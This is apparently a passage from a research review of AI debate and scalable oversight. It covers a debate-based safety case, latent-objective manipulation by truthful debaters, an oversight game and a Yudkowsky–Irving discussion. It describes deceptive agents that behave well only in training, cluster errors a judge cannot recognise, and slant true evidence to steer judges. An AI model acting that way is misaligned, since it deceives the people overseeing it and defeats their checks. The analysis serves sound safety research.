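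The second part can fail even if nobody makes a mistake about any single branch. Alice might use "robust" in one branch to mean that a result holds for most models, and in another to mean that it holds for all of them. Each judge sees a claim that is correct as worded, but the combined argument is invalid. Cross-examination catches this by asking copies of Alice what the word means. Prover–estimator debate doesn't catch it, and Buhl and colleagues hope that someone can combine the two methods. M can also miss truths that experts know only through experience. Buhl and colleagues think this is especially plausible in AI research, where good judgement about what to try next can be hard to defend step by step.

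The third claim is about behaviour that changes after training. New questions may differ from the training questions, or the agent may have behaved well only because it was in training. The developer therefore keeps running debates about the agent's answers and actions, and updates the agent every k steps using the same rewards. The agent then loses reward for any misbehaviour the debates expose.

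The final paper has to pass a stricter test. A version of the model trained for the purpose debates the paper n times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. Suppose a bad paper passes one debate in ten. If the results are independent, it passes three debates only once in a thousand. But if the judge never recognises its flaw, it passes every time. Repetition also makes the developer more likely to reject a good paper. One that passes each debate with a probability of 95% has only about a 60% chance of passing ten independent debates.

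### Why single errors must not be catastrophic

The fourth claim is necessary because the first three leave some errors in place. Let h be the most harm that a single decision can do, and T the number of decisions. Leaving out constant factors, Buhl and colleagues give the following bound on the total loss compared with a fully aligned system:

h · k · √T + h · ε′ · T

The first term is the loss from correcting the agent after the fact, and it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The second comes from errors that remain even in equilibrium, and it never levels off. If k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, the two terms are equal after a million decisions, and most of the loss after that comes from the remaining errors.

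Whether this is tolerable depends on h. Ten thousand decisions with an error rate of 1% contain about 100 bad ones. The company can accept that if each wastes at most an hour of a researcher's time, but not if any one of them could release dangerous software, because retraining would come too late.

Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if harm requires many bad actions. They assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, and argue that the agent can't make enough of them to cause harm. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage takes at least 30 bad actions. If errors occur independently, fewer than one run in a million will have that many.

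A deceptive agent's errors need not be independent. It could behave perfectly in two runs and take 30 bad actions in the third, which gives the same average error rate as 10 bad actions in each run. Debates during the run make this harder, because a series of exposed errors would lower the agent's reward and trigger retraining. But they don't help with errors that the judge can't recognise, and a clever agent would choose those. The argument also assumes that runs can't build on each other. Resetting the data centre is meant to ensure this, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

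There are two tentative ideas for settings where a single error could be catastrophic, though neither comes with a guarantee. The developer could put several candidate actions through debate before the agent takes any of them. People may also be less likely to miss severe errors than trivial ones, so the errors that survive training might mostly be harmless.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and they present the sketch as a guide to what research is missing. The argument needs all four claims to hold, so even a complete theory of the game can't make up for a missing exploration guarantee.

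### Winning with a choice of true arguments

Even an agent that always gives the right answer has some freedom in how it argues. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice has many pieces of evidence she could use to prove that it is. If she also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance, she can choose the pieces that point that way. Everything she says is true and the verdict is correct, but the judge comes away blaming poor maintenance, a claim the debate never tested.

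They give each debater two objectives. The task objective Φ measures success in the debate, here whether the debater wins. The latent objective Ψ measures some other effect of the exchange. The debater maximises

Φ + λΨ

where λ ≥ 0 is how much it cares about the second. It can choose among all strategies whose expected success is at least some threshold γ. When it uses this freedom to pursue Ψ, Holland and colleagues speak of task-admissible latent optimisation.

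Suppose one argument about the bridge wins 95% of the time and doesn't mention maintenance, while another wins 94% of the time and fully serves the latent objective, so that Ψ = 1. With λ = 0.1, the first is worth 0.95 to Alice and the second 1.04. Rewarding victory puts only slight pressure on her to prefer the first argument, and would put none if both won equally often.

To get a precise result, Holland and colleagues define Ψ as the number of bits of information that the judge's view of the debate contains about a hidden hypothesis, beyond what the question reveals. If the hypothesis is equally likely to be true or false, 0 bits means that the debate reveals nothing about it, and 1 bit means that the debate reveals whether it is true.

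In doubly-efficient debate with varying human answers, Alice states a probability at each step. The judge can only check that this probability is accurate to within a margin, so Alice can still win with a small bias inside it. If each bias stays below 1/(16d), where d = 150K, Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that M outputs yes. Larger biases give Bob grounds to object.

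Small biases can add up across rounds. With a bias of size Δ in each of T rounds, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until little is left to reveal. The whole transcript then reveals a great deal about something nobody asked about, even though each statement passes inspection.

The theorem concerns very long debates. For K = 1, the largest bias that counts as safe for Alice in the theorem is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Revealing most of the hidden information through such biases would take almost six million rounds, ignoring constant factors. The bridge example is probably a better guide to the practical danger, because a debater who writes free text has far more freedom than one who states probabilities.

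Information about a side issue also isn't harmful in itself. An engineer who honestly explains why a bridge is unsafe will often reveal the cause. Ψ doesn't distinguish a helpful explanation from a slanted one, or depend on whether the judge notices the information. Holland and colleagues mention an alternative that would measure how close the judge's belief comes to the one the debater wants the judge to hold, which is nearer to what people mean by manipulation.

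Rewarding debaters for accuracy doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a debater may value its latent objective more than the extra reward. Holland and colleagues instead let Bob make a new objection, that Alice's statements over the last W rounds lean consistently in one direction. The judge compares those statements with human answers, and Alice loses if the average deviation is too large. Random errors partly cancel out in the average, so the judge can detect a smaller bias than it could in a single round.

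With this rule, an unbiased Alice who is right still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a constant bias of 1/(d√W) or more wins less than 1% of the time. For K = 1, a window of 100 rounds catches biases of 1/1,500 or more, but it takes 256 rounds to catch the biases of 1/2,400 that single checks miss. The rule also makes the protocol less efficient, because the judge has to audit every round in the window instead of the single step that an ordinary objection concerns. Holland and colleagues present the rule as a defence against the persistent bias they studied and don't claim that it keeps everything else out of the transcript.

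Buhl and colleagues had noticed a similar gap in their safety case. Debating whether a paper contains false claims may not catch true claims that mislead, and several choices that each look harmless could do harm together. Debating the agent's actions as it prepares the paper would help somewhat, and they say they are working on a further method called unexploitable search.

### A human who also makes choices

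In nearly all these models, the judge follows a fixed rule, whereas a real overseer decides how carefully to read, when to ask for help and whether to trust the system in each case.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the human as a player. An AI agent chooses between acting on its own and asking, while the human chooses between trusting the agent and overseeing it. If the agent asks, the human's choice determines what happens next, which may be a correction or a shutdown. Under certain conditions on the payoffs, the agent can't benefit from acting more independently in a way that harms the human. The game models when an agent should defer, so it has no second debater or argument to judge, but it includes the human's decision about whether to oversee, which debate models leave out.

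An invented example shows what difference this decision can make. Alice either answers honestly or lies, and the judge either checks her answer carefully or trusts it. A check always exposes a lie. The first number in each cell is Alice's payoff and the second is the judge's.

| | Judge checks | Judge trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice lies | −4, −1 | 1, −10 |

If Alice is always honest, the judge has no reason to spend effort on checking, but if the judge never checks, Alice gains by lying. In the only equilibrium, the judge checks 20% of the time and Alice lies 10% of the time. A heavier penalty for a detected lie makes the judge check less often but doesn't change how often Alice lies. For example, raising the penalty from 4 to 9 halves the judge's checking rate to 10%.

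If the judge commits to checking slightly more than 20% of answers, Alice is always honest and the judge's average loss falls from 1 to just over 0.2. Theorems with a fixed judge assume this commitment. People find it hard to keep under a heavy workload, as the software reviewers did. A developer can keep it more easily by having a model judge every debate with the same care, but then she depends on the model's verdicts matching a careful person's.

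Treating the human as a player also gives the human ways to defend against persuasion. Stafford remarks that people can decide whether to expose themselves to persuasion, and that the participants in the persuasion experiments talked for 14 minutes on average. A judge who doesn't have to read everything both debaters write could stop reading or call in a second judge, and the standard models include neither option.

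### Yudkowsky and Irving on scalable oversight

In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving discussed these problems for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Yudkowsky has long written about the dangers of advanced AI. Irving co-wrote both the 2018 debate paper and the safety case, and is now chief scientist at Resolution. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records their conversation.

Yudkowsky and Irving began by stating beliefs that each thought the other would reject, and raised or lowered a hand to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky first said that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could achieve superalignment, the alignment of AI systems much more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution's work is supposed to reduce the risk, followed by an in-depth discussion of scalable oversight.

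Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so no theorem about debate can refute it. The safety case gives it some support, because a company would need to find an exploration guarantee, measure human error in fields without known answers, keep its data centre isolated and never skip the retraining, probably while competing with other companies. A mistake in any of these could invalidate the safety case without anyone noticing.

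The same document answers by proposing to align a slightly superhuman system first, in a setting where single errors do little harm, rather than a vastly superhuman one in one step. That system would then help with the alignment research that later systems will need. If this works, human institutions only have to manage the first step. The disagreement is then partly about whether people could trust alignment research from a system that is honest most of the time, when the remaining errors may be exactly those they can't see.

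In an online comment about his guarantee for prover–estimator debate, Irving stresses that the arguments must be stable and that Alice must know how to answer the claims correctly. Without the second condition, one could rewrite any problem in an algebraic form that spreads the answer over many values. There would always seem to be plenty of independent evidence, and the argument would count as stable, but Alice might have no way of working out the values.

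Irving also thinks that most experiments on scalable oversight since the original work on obfuscated arguments have been too weak to detect such arguments. If that is right, their absence from the experiments so far is little evidence that they would be rare in training. He hopes for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments.
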